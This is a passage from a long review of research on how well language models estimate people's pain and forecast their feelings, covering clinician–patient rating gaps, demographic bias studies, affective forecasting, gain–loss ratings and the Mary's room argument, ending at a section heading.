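Misjudging someone's pain can affect their medical treatment. A scan can show a broken bone but not how much it hurts, so clinicians usually ask patients to rate their pain, often from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). This self-report is the standard measure of pain, and a model's estimate is accurate if it matches the patient's rating.

The same injury can hurt one person much more than another. In *EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* (2025), researchers heated volunteers' skin with very short laser pulses and found the energy at which each person rated the pain 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. On average, a rating of 30 took 480 millijoules and a rating of 50 took 530, with a standard deviation between people of 40 millijoules. On those figures, a pulse that the average person rates 50 would get about 66 from someone one standard deviation more sensitive and about 34 from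 someone one standard deviation less sensitive. Predicting the average rating of 50 from the pulse's energy alone would therefore be off by about 16 points for both.

People can also rate a pain's intensity separately from its unpleasantness. A runner's legs may ache as intensely after she wins a race as when she has flu, but the ache after the race may bother her much less. A question such as "How bad is the pain?" could be about either, so some researchers use a scale for each.

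### How well clinicians judge pain

Clinicians usually rate patients' pain lower than the patients do. *Professionals underestimate patients' pain*, a 2018 review, covered 80 studies with 20,496 patients and counted ratings as different if they were at least 10% of the scale apart. According to *Delivery of Multimodal Analgesia to Effectively Treat Acute Pain*, professionals underestimated pain in 78% of the studies, overestimated it in 1% and matched the patients in 21%. The gap tended to be larger when the pain was more severe.

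In *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, 100 patients rated their pain at 8.24 out of 10 on average, while 36 nurses rated it at 6.77. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.53. The nurses must also have misjudged which patients were in more pain, because rating everyone 1.5 points too low would have produced a perfect correlation.

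According to *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, clinicians' underestimation of patients' pain begins during university training, grows with experience and mostly affects women and ethnic minorities. One theory is that clinicians who often see severe pain change their idea of what counts as extreme. If so, part of the gap comes from how people use the scale, and a nurse's 7 may sometimes describe the same pain as a patient's 8.

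A patient's later improvement doesn't show that they exaggerated their pain. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* argues that emergency doctors' ratings were probably more objective, because every patient whose pain the doctors rated lower than the patient did went on to improve. But people in severe pain can improve too, and a patient who starts at 9 has more room to improve than one who starts at 4.

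### Reading pain from a patient's own words

A model could estimate pain from a patient's own account, from a description of an injury or procedure, or from the measured strength of a stimulus such as heat. Estimating from the patient's account should be easiest, because it already contains a report of the feeling.

Sometimes the account includes a pain rating. In a pilot test for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave four open models short emergency cases with lines such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two models repeated the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of their answers. Repeating the rating is sensible, but it doesn't require knowing how much a kidney stone hurts. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before their main tests.

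Longer accounts are harder to summarise in one number. *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models* (Amidei, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) used 43 accounts written in Spanish by people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes long-lasting pain. The patients described their past and current pain, their treatments and how the pain affected their lives. A psychologist and a physiotherapist rated the severity of each patient's pain and suffering from 0 to 10. In April 2024, GPT-4 rated the same accounts ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1.

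Amidei and colleagues report weighted agreement of about 0.95 between GPT-4 and the experts. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, and most of the ratings fell between 6 and 10, so even unrelated ratings would often have been close. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.66 between the two experts but only 0.45 to 0.51 between GPT-4 and either expert. GPT-4's typical error against the experts' average was 1.20 points, compared with 1.45 for a program that gave every patient the same average score.

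The patients had also filled in questionnaires, including one about how fibromyalgia had affected their lives over the previous seven days. The table shows how the severity ratings correlated with the patients' answers.

| Who rated severity | Impact of fibromyalgia | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, temperature 1 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

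GPT-4 did about as well as the experts, but the study is too small to show which was better. With 43 people, a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.07 to 0.60. For the impact of fibromyalgia, GPT-4's results at its two temperature settings also differed more from each other than either did from the experts' results.

The questionnaire asks about physical functioning, overall impact and a range of symptoms, so it isn't a direct measure of pain either. It also covers only the past week, while many of the accounts covered years. Even a reader who judged everyone's pain perfectly would therefore not reach a correlation of 1 with the questionnaire scores. The severity ratings correlated with depression about as strongly as with the impact of fibromyalgia, perhaps because the experts and GPT-4 were both told to consider overall suffering as well as pain.

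A model's pain ratings can match experts' ratings without matching the patients' own. If a patient would rate her pain 8, but two experts read her account and choose 7, a model that also gives a 7 agrees perfectly with the experts but is a point too low about the patient. GPT-4's average severity rating was about 8.1, compared with about 7.4 for the experts, even though its instructions warned against inflated scores. Amidei and colleagues describe this as a slight overestimate, but if the experts underestimated the pain, as clinicians usually do, GPT-4 may have been closer to the patients. The researchers didn't compare its scores with the patients' own pain ratings, so their results don't show whether it was.

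In a second check, two other experts read GPT-4's scores and explanations, and both generally agreed that they would use them to help assess patients. Seeing GPT-4's answers first may have influenced their opinions, and they too were judging other people's pain. GPT-4's explanation for one severity score of 4 included the patient's own current rating of "between 3 and 4".

Lee, You and Dildine (2026), in *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, compared models' scores with people's own pain ratings, although the models were scoring catastrophizing rather than pain itself. They studied 91 adults with chronic pain who regularly took opioids. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write for ten minutes about their worst pain flare-up, a good day or whatever came to mind. The participants then held a hand in water at 4°C for up to two minutes. They rated the intensity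 and unpleasantness of their pain from 0 to 100 before writing, after writing and after the cold water.

Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each text for pain catastrophizing, which means dwelling on pain, magnifying its threat and feeling helpless about it. Their scores correlated strongly with those of human readers (0.73 to 0.86). All four models gave higher scores to the group that wrote about flare-ups, but the groups did not differ in their own answers to catastrophizing questionnaires. Lee and colleagues suggest that the text scores measured something the questionnaires did not. But the researchers had told that group to describe their worst pain and what went wrong, so the higher scores may mostly reflect the assigned topic.

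None of the models' scores correlated significantly with pain intensity at any of the three times. Only Gemini's correlated significantly with unpleasantness after writing (0.23) and with people's reports of catastrophizing during the cold-water test (0.22). These two results could be due to chance, because the researchers tested dozens of correlations and, with 91 people, a correlation of about 0.21 is enough for statistical significance. The scores correlated more clearly with anxiety before and just after writing (0.24 to 0.41).

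The models agreed closely with readers of the text, but their scores had almost no relationship with how much pain the writers reported. Lee and colleagues had expected little relationship with pain intensity, since someone can be in severe pain without catastrophizing. The result therefore isn't evidence that models fail to predict pain when asked.

A much larger comparison with patients is under way. In *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, Zhang, Wilson and colleagues (2026) plan to have a model identify severe pain from the medical notes of 3,725 American veterans and compare the results with the veterans' own ratings. They expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Some notes may include a patient's numerical rating, so the researchers would need to separate those from notes where the model has to infer the severity.

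### Estimating pain from an injury or a stimulus

Without the patient's account, a model has to rely on what it has learned about how much things hurt. In their main tests, Young and Matthews described patients' symptoms and behaviour and asked for "your assessment of the patient's true pain". One patient had sudden pain in his side, had vomited twice and couldn't sit still. But the patients were fictional, so the answers couldn't be checked against anyone's actual pain.

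Other studies also don't compare models' ratings with patients' own. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, asked GPT-4, Gemini Pro and 222 medical trainees to rate the pain of patients with kidney stones or fractures. The median ratings were 7 for GPT-4, 6 for Gemini and 8 for the trainees. But the trainees were rating other people's pain, which clinicians tend to underestimate, so a model can match their ratings without being accurate. Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, used 40 real patients' cases. They tested whether the models' pain ratings changed with race and sex, but didn't compare them with the patients' own ratings.

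Models also give very similar ratings to everyone with the same injury. In Young and Matthews' first study, differences between the six cases explained 86% to 100% of the variation in each model's ratings. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave each case the same number every time. A single rating may be the best answer available from the injury alone, but real patients with that injury would give a range of ratings.

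Researchers can test predictions like these against real patients. *Development and prospective validation of postoperative pain prediction from preoperative EHR data* describes POPS, a machine-learning program that predicts a patient's highest pain rating on the day of surgery and each of the next four days. Its developers used the records of 234,274 surgical patients, and in a later group of patients it predicted pain more accurately than clinicians on all five days. But POPS is not a language model, and it learned from earlier patients' ratings. There appears to be no good study of whether a language model can predict patients' pain ratings from a description of an injury or operation.

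Ratings of words and films don't fill this gap. Ogg and colleagues tested ratings of the emotions that words evoke, not of how painful the things they name would be. In Suominen's film study, GPT-4.1 did best on "empathic pain", but those ratings described viewers' feelings while watching, not those of an injured person.

There also appears to be no good study of whether language models can predict pain from a physical stimulus. A researcher could tell a model the temperature of some water and how long someone's hand was in it, then compare its prediction with that person's rating. Lee and colleagues had ratings of cold-water pain, but they gave the models only the writing to score. Controlled stimuli like these could help test what models know about sensation, if the answers weren't in their training data. The average laser energies in *EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* are published,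 for example, so even someone born unable to feel pain could look them up.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of 25 open models that tracks statements about painful situations. This doesn't settle whether models can predict how much an event hurts, because a model could recognise that a statement is about pain without being able to make that prediction.

### Bias between patient groups

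Most research on models' pain estimates has looked for bias, because clinicians treat some groups' pain less than others'. In one emergency-department study that Young and Matthews cite, men and women reported similar pain, but 56% of the men received an opioid, compared with only 45% of the women. A model trained on text by and about clinicians could learn the same pattern.

Young and Matthews tested for this by changing only the patient's race and sex in each case, either stating them or using a name that suggested them. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10. Under a less strict correction, six differences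 were significant, and in all six the Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioid treatment.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. The study's estimates were less precise for treatment than for pain ratings, so they don't rule out modest differences in who is offered opioids.

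Young, Enichen and colleagues also found no effect of race or sex on the recommendations of GPT-4 and Gemini. Deb and Rodman found no overall racial difference in pain ratings, but Black patients were less likely to get a high rating when the rater endorsed more false beliefs about biological differences between races. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of these beliefs, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. The estimate of the beliefs' effect on ratings was very imprecise and combined the models with the trainees, so it is weak evidence about either model alone.

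Studies of treatment advice are less reassuring. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 1,000 cases, each with 34 versions of the patient's background. According to Leyfman's summary, *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, the models often recommended more or stronger opioids for marginalised groups while labelling them as high risk. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that Chinese models agreed slightly more with statements about pain treatment when the patient was male. Treatment advice also depends on judgements about risk, so these differences don't necessarily reflect different estimates of patients' pain.

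Changing only the patient's identity can't reveal bias that is already in the description. Suppose two patients are in equal pain, but a doctor writes "severe pain" for one and "some discomfort" for the other. A model that ignored race and sex could still underestimate the second patient's pain. Zhang and colleagues note that clinicians document pain differently depending on patients' backgrounds, and that nobody knows how much this would bias models that read the notes. *PAINT* (2026), a collection of medical exam questions and clinical texts in four languages, could help researchers study these differences. They would also need the patients' own ratings to find out whether a model underestimates one group's pain.

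## Affective forecasting: how people will feel later

Affective forecasting is predicting how someone will feel later, such as how a patient will feel about an operation a year after having it. People forecast their own feelings whenever they choose a job or a place to live, and psychologists have found that they tend to make the same few kinds of mistakes.

These errors make forecasting a useful test of whether a language model has learned how people end up feeling or only how they expect to feel. If people always felt as they expected to, a model that had learned only their expectations would score just as well.

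### How people's forecasts go wrong

The best-known error is impact bias, which means overestimating how strongly and for how long a future event will affect one's feelings. For example, in *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their university granted or refused them tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference for the first five years. But people who had already been refused tenure were not significantly less happy than those who had received it. The predictions and the happiness reports came from different people, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular professor was wrong.

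The paper's title refers to one proposed cause, which is that people rarely allow for how they will come to terms with a setback. They find reasons to think it was for the best, or decide that the committee was unfair, and these habits protect them somewhat as an immune system does. People also tend to think only about the event itself and forget that work, meals and friends will still take up most of their attention. And they misjudge how they will feel in a state different from their present one, as when someone who has just eaten plans for being hungry.

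People also seem to judge a painful experience mostly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasts. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more. Neglecting length is an error of memory, but people use their memories to decide what to go through again.

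Part of the impact bias may come from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose a researcher asks a voter how happy she will be a week after the election if her candidate loses. She imagines thinking about the defeat and answers 2 out of 9. A week after the defeat, the researcher asks how happy she is in general. She isn't thinking about the election and answers 6. Her forecast looks four points too low, but she may have correctly predicted how she feels when she thinks about the defeat.

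Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) made this argument in *Accuracy and Artifact*. People accurately predicted the intensity of their feelings about an election result or an exam grade when they were asked about those feelings both before and after the event. They overestimated when the second question was about their feelings in general, and most of them had misread the first question as being about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that the bias also appears in studies without this problem. The dispute matters for tests of models too, because a model that answers 2 for the voter could be right about one question and badly wrong about the other.

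### Expected feelings and later reports

The text that models learn from includes both people's forecasts of their feelings and their later reports of how they felt. Someone may write before a break-up that they would never get over it, then mention two years later that they are glad it happened. A model could learn to answer "How will I feel if we split up?" with either the forecast or the later report.

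It is unclear which kind of text influences models more. People probably write more about a break-up while it hurts than after they have stopped caring. If so, a model might overestimate how long the pain lasts, even without learning from anyone's forecasts. But models have also learned from psychologists' writing about impact bias that people usually recover sooner than they expect. A model could predict a quick recovery from that fact alone, as a student could after one lecture.

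The high scores in earlier sections don't show that models can predict how people will feel later, because the human ratings often came from people imagining an event. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, for example, participants imagined being in each scenario, so their ratings were closer to forecasts than to reports of a feeling. A model that matched those ratings perfectly could still repeat the participants' mistakes about how they would feel.

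A direct test would need a forecast and a later report from the same people about the same event. Psychologists already collect both, as in the study of career videos whose participants rated their feelings before and after watching. No good study appears to have tested which of the two ratings a language model predicts better. Existing research covers parts of the problem: how models rate gains and losses, whether programs can predict changes in mood, and how well models estimate people's life satisfaction.

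### How models rate gains and losses

People don't feel twice as happy about winning twice as much money. In prospect theory, which psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain risky choices, the value of a gain or loss grows more slowly as the amount rises, and losses count for more than equal gains. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested whether models' ratings of feelings follow the same pattern.

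The researchers adapted a gambling task from an earlier study of people. They told each model it would pick one of two shapes at random, with a 50% chance of winning (or losing) a stated amount between £0.20 and £12, and otherwise getting nothing. The model then rated how it would feel about that win or loss, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Nine of the ten models were ordinary assistants, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tenth, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model, trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. The researchers ran each assistant model 30 times in June 2026 and treated each run as a participant.

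They summarised the ratings with a power function. For a gain of *x* pounds, the rating is

v(x) = β · x^ρ

where β is the rating for £1 and ρ controls how fast the ratings grow. If ρ is 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating. If ρ is 0, every amount gets the same rating. Losses have the same formula with a minus sign and their own values of β and ρ.

For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, β was 18.4 for gains and the exponent ρ was 0.20. Winning £1 therefore rates 18.4, and winning £10 rates 18.4 × 10^0.20, or about 29. Ten times the money multiplies the rating by only 1.6, compared with 7.6 under the standard human estimate of 0.88 for the exponent. Across the nine assistant models, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini was among the most extreme, and on its fitted curve winning 20p rates about 46 out of 50.

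The human figure of 0.88 comes from people's choices between gambles, not from ratings of their feelings, so the comparison is only rough. It also puts the models at a disadvantage, because each of their ratings came from a separate prompt that didn't indicate whether £1 was a large or small amount in this study. People in the original gambling task rated one outcome after another and could compare them.

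Marks and Vollberg therefore tested Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano in two further conditions. In one, they showed the model its earlier answers, since a person would remember theirs. In the other, they had it rate all the outcomes in a single list. The table shows Kimi K2.5's ratings for £1 and £10, as estimated from its fitted curves.

| How Kimi K2.5 saw the outcomes | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
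|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 18 | 29 | −15 | −23 |
| With its earlier answers | 11 | 40 | −13 | −42 |
| All together | 5 | 42 | −6 | −44 |

When Kimi K2.5 saw everything together, its ratings were nearly proportional to the money, and GPT-5 nano's were even closer, with exponents of 0.98. When the models could see their earlier answers, the setup closest to what people did, their exponents were between 0.34 and 0.56. These are still below 0.88, but much closer to it than the exponents from separate prompts. Both models showed the same progression in a second study about rises and falls in a share price.

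Rating a whole list at once may encourage a model to spread its ratings evenly, whatever they mean. That can't fully explain why the ratings became more proportional, because they also did so when the model answered one question at a time with its conversation history in view. In everyday use, though, someone asks a chatbot about a single event without a list for comparison, so the flattest curves are probably the relevant ones. An answer about losing £12 might be hardly more serious than one about losing £2.

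### Gains that outweigh losses

In separate prompts, eight of the nine assistant models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. The difference was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, which rated wins of £6 to £12 at the maximum of about 50 but equal losses at only about −26. For amounts up to £2, it rated wins at about 38 and losses at about −10. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses as more intense below about £2 and gains as more intense above it.

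People don't show this pattern, since they rated gains and losses about equally in the original gambling task. When they make choices, though, they usually give a loss more weight than an equal gain, 2.25 times as much by the standard estimate. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) found that people expected losing money in a gamble to affect them more than winning the same amount. When they actually gambled, losing hurt less than they had predicted, partly because they were good at explaining the loss away.

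Gambling could therefore be a good test, because people's forecasts differ from their feelings in a known direction. A model that had learned people's forecasts should rate losses as more intense than gains, while one that had learned their experiences should rate the two about equally. The models' ratings in separate prompts fit neither pattern.

Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models got this pattern from language. Positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in many languages, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones, and a model could learn that bias from how people talk about outcomes. The pattern may not come from the training that makes assistants agreeable and upbeat, because the base model had no such training and also favoured gains, with a rating of about 41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. This evidence is weak because it comes from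 one model and an earlier version of the prompts, and the provider withdrew the model before the researchers could test it again.

The tendency to rate gains as more intense than losses was also less stable than the flattening. When the models saw all the outcomes together, GPT-5 nano no longer showed this tendency, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses as slightly more intense. In the condition most like the human task, Kimi K2.5 showed no clear difference, while GPT-5 nano rated gains as more intense for small amounts and losses as more intense above about £10. The contrast with people is therefore clearest where the models had less information than people did.

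The models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. Most usually took the option with the higher average payout, and they weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains. Their ratings of feelings did not reliably explain these choices better than the amounts of money did.

The prompts addressed the model as a participant and asked how it would feel, so these results don't measure how well a model predicts people's feelings. Marks and Vollberg chose this approach to match the studies of people, and they don't treat the answers as evidence that models feel anything. They say that predictions of a user's feelings still need to be tested. GPT-4o mini might give a quite different answer if asked how most people would feel about finding 20p.

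### Forecasting real moods

Testing a forecast of people's feelings requires knowing how they later felt. SemEval, an annual competition in which teams of researchers build programs for the same language tasks, provided such data in 2026. Its Task 2 used entries by American service-industry workers, who repeatedly wrote about how they were feeling and rated their valence and arousal. About half the entries were short essays and the rest were lists of feeling words. The training data had 2,764 entries from 137 people.

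One part of the competition was to estimate how writers felt at the time of writing. The winning team, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), gave GPT-5 examples of rated entries (*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*). GPT-5's estimates correlated with the writers' own ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. For a simpler program based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, the correlations were 0.557 and 0.299.

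Another part was to predict how much a person's ratings would change between one entry and the next. The same team also won this part, with a small program that used the person's recent ratings and a few numbers it had learned about each person. It didn't use the text of the entries. *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting* (Noor, Latif and colleagues, 2026) later compared forecasts with and without text on the same data. The table shows how predicted changes correlated with real ones.

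| Forecast of the next change | Uses text | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues' winning program | No | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| Noor and colleagues' program based on ratings | No | 0.659 | 0.658 |
| The person's last rating alone | No | 0.615 | 0.670 |
| The last rating and BERT's reading of the text | Yes | 0.430 | 0.405 |
| Noor and colleagues' program with text | Yes | 0.316 | 0.284 |

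Noor and colleagues conclude that predicting a present feeling and forecasting a change depend on different information. One of their examples shows why text might be of little use for forecasting a change. A student wrote, "I feel content. Calm," and gave the highest possible valence rating. About seven hours later, the student felt dizzy and gave the lowest. Even a reader who understood people well could not have predicted this from the first entry.

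But the high scores without text are less impressive than they look, because a change is partly predictable from its starting point. The student who gave the highest rating could only stay there or fall. More generally, suppose ratings are equally spread out at both times and successive ratings have a correlation of φ. The correlation between the first rating and the change that follows is then

r = −√((1 − φ) / 2)

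If successive moods were completely unrelated, φ would be 0 and *r* would be −0.71. A program that predicted a fall after high ratings and a rise after low ones would then score 0.71, even though the last mood would give no information about the next one. The score of 0.615 for valence is about what we would expect if φ were 0.25, in which case the last rating would explain only about 6% of the variance in the next one. The real data may not fit these assumptions exactly, but predictions based on the last rating can score very well on this task mostly because unusually good and bad moods tend not to last.

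The last rating also measures directly how the person feels now, which the text shows only indirectly, so it isn't surprising that the text added little. Including the text even lowered the score, probably because BERT turns each entry into hundreds of numbers, and with so few people a program can easily find patterns in those numbers that don't hold for anyone else.

Large language models did somewhat better than these text programs, but still not well. When Hryhoryeva and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from 2025, to predict changes on a separate set of entries, its best correlations were 0.469 for valence and 0.607 for arousal. Predictions based on the last rating alone had correlations of 0.520 and 0.609. The model's average errors were slightly smaller, so the two methods were about equally good. GPT-5 was better at estimating present feelings, but the team didn't report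 forecasts from it.

Text may be more useful for predicting lasting changes than for predicting the next few hours. An essay about a divorce or a new job, for example, is probably a better guide to how its writer will feel over the coming months than to how they will feel that evening. In *UAlberta at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Ho, Bui and colleagues (2026) used only methods for numerical series to predict the next change, but used a language model's representation of the text to predict longer-term shifts.

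The assistant professors knew which event their forecasts were about, whereas the programs had to predict a mood without knowing what would happen in the meantime. The organisers' data include a rating of how the writer felt at the time of each entry but no forecast by the writer, so they can't show whether a model repeats people's forecasting errors or corrects them.

### Forecasting the next reaction in a conversation

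Forecasting should be easier if the cause of the feeling is known and the reaction comes within seconds. *Hi-EF* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 3,069 exchanges between two people, taken from television. Each exchange consists of four short clips. The program gets the first three, the third of which shows one person speaking, and has to predict which of seven emotions the other person will show in the fourth.

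The best program chose the right emotion 35% of the time. Its accuracy averaged 24% when each of the seven emotions counted equally, compared with 14% for guessing. Because that average is lower than 35%, the program was probably much better on common emotions than on rare ones. It was right 31% of the time when given only the clip just before the reaction, and adding the two earlier clips raised that to 35%.

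These results are weak evidence about today's language models, because the program combined older components for processing video, sound and text, and the researchers trained it on about 2,000 exchanges. The correct answers also came from observers rather than from the people in the clips. Five people labelled each exchange, and a professor chose or improved on their answers. In the clips from drama, the person on screen was an actor following a script. A program with a perfect score would have learned what viewers think a character feels next, which may be easier to predict than a real person's reaction because scriptwriters make characters react in ways that an audience can follow.

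### Predicting life satisfaction

Impact bias is partly a mistake about how much circumstances matter in the long run. Someone who expects unemployment to make her miserable for years may be overestimating its effect. Researchers can look for similar mistakes in a model by describing people's circumstances to it and asking how satisfied those people are with their lives.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models predicted the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries, using answers to the World Values Survey from 2017 to 2022. Each model received a profile of each person, with details such as age, income, health, job and country, and rated that person's well-being from 0 to 10. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all small or old by current standards.

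The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points. Ordinary regression, which calculates a weight for each detail, had an error of 1.37. The regression had a large advantage because it learned its weights from 80% of the people in the survey, while the models relied on their earlier training. All the methods made their largest errors for people with low satisfaction. Predictions that stay near the average always have this problem, but it was worse for the language models.

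Survey respondents who were unemployed or in poor health reported lower satisfaction, but all four models predicted an even larger gap. Three models also predicted that education would raise satisfaction much more than it did after accounting for income and other details. These errors resemble impact bias, because the models seem to overestimate how much some circumstances matter.

The models also gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had, so they did not exaggerate every factor. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models follow what people emphasise in writing, where education is a mark of success and unemployment is a disaster. That would explain why they gave some factors too much weight and others too little, whereas impact bias would explain only the first kind of error. Because the survey compares different people at one time, it can't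 show how much one person's satisfaction falls after losing a job, or how soon it recovers, which a forecast would have to get right.

The models also underestimated differences between countries. After adjusting for people's individual circumstances, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the United States. They underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Telling Claude that average satisfaction is lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions improved its predictions there but didn't eliminate the error, and it also changed the predictions for other regions.

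To investigate how models reach these predictions, the researchers wrote fake papers about invented circumstances. The papers claimed, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion are less so. The researchers then asked the models about people whose circumstances fell between these, such as someone who hears messages from mythical beings or keeps a dragon as a pet. GPT, Gemma and Llama gave gradually lower ratings as the description moved from unicorn voices towards dinosaurs. When the fake papers reversed the claims, the ratings reversed too. Claude's ratings moved in the same direction, but the change was not statistically significant.

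Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that models rely on similar wording instead of understanding the concepts. But a sensible person whose only evidence was that unicorn voices make people happier might reasonably guess that messages from other mythical beings do too. There is no fact about dinosaur companions that a deeper understanding could have revealed. The experiment shows that models extend new claims to similar cases, which a person with a good theory of happiness would also have to do.

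Models may be better at predicting which life people would choose. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in features such as income, length of life and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

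A model can do this just by choosing what most people choose, as it could under the majority scoring in Gandhi and colleagues' study. The choices also reflect what people expect to like, because nobody in the study had lived either life. The assistant professors would almost certainly have chosen a life with tenure over one without it. A model could have predicted that choice and still made the same mistake they did about how happy they would be afterwards.

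## Experiential knowledge and description fluency: two explanations of a good score

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who knows everything about an experience except what it is like to have it. Mary is a brilliant neurophysiologist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*). She learns all the physical facts about colour vision, including exactly how light from the sky affects the eye and brain and leads someone to say "The sky is blue." Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. In a 2022 survey, 82% of respondents said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

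Mary gains experiential knowledge of colour when she leaves her room. A language model may be like Mary before she leaves, because it has learned about grief and pain from what people have written. To judge what its scores show, we need to know whether Mary's new knowledge would help her predict how other people react.

### What Mary gains

Jackson's own answer was that Mary learns a new fact about people's experience, which can't be a physical fact because she already knew all of those. The new fact wouldn't help her predict what people say, because she could already work out that people looking at the sky would say "blue". Herbert Feigl had used a similar example in 1958, about a Martian who has no compassion or piety and watches people commemorate the armistice. Feigl supposed that the Martian could predict everything people do and say there, but it would still lack the kind of empathy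 that depends on having had such feelings.

If Feigl was right, a perfect score is possible without experiential knowledge. But he assumed the perfect predictions for the sake of argument, so his example doesn't show that anyone could make them in practice. People know far less than the Martian, and a bereaved person may know things about grief that are hard to learn any other way.

Many philosophers who think that everything is physical reply that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The encyclopedia compares her to John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam but believe that he himself is in Venice. Remembering who he is doesn't make him better at telling people where John is. Similarly, Mary's new way of knowing about red might not improve her predictions about anyone else.

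David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise colours, rather than new facts. In 1983 Lewis also listed the ability to predict one's own behaviour "by imaginative experiments". This account gives experiential knowledge its clearest role in prediction. Someone who has been humiliated in public can imagine it happening in a new setting and notice how she would react. If a model had such abilities, they could help explain its scores. But a good score wouldn't show that the model had them, because the model might reach the same answers without imagining anything.

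Critics doubt that experiential knowledge consists only of abilities. Earl Conee's example is Martha, who is very good at picturing shades halfway between two that she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red, which she has never seen, is midway between burgundy and fire red. Martha can now imagine cherry red, but Conee argues that she doesn't know what it is like to see it until she does imagine it. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that people need experiential knowledge before they can acquire the abilities. Even if the critics are right, experiential knowledge could help people make predictions, since it usually brings these abilities with it.

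Conee himself thinks that Mary becomes acquainted with colour, meaning that she is now directly aware of something she had only known about before. This acquaintance is neither knowledge of a fact nor a skill, so by itself it would not raise her score on any test.

Daniel Dennett doubts that Mary would learn anything. He argues that someone who knew everything physical about colour vision could work out what colours look like, and would notice if a trickster showed her a blue banana. If he is right, enough description would provide experiential knowledge. But Mary's knowledge of colour vision is complete, and no model knows nearly that much about feelings, so Dennett's argument gives little reason to think current models know what feelings are like.

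Experiential knowledge isn't enough for accurate predictions either. Martine Nida-Rümelin's example is Marianna, who also grows up in a black-and-white room and then sees red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but never the sky. Someone shows her red, blue, green and yellow slides. She now knows what it is like to see each colour, but she doesn't know which one other people see when they look at the sky, and she may guess red. The readers who thought the funeral organiser was sad made a similar mistake. They had presumably all felt proud at some point, but they didn't realise that the organiser had felt proud.

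### Being told what something is like

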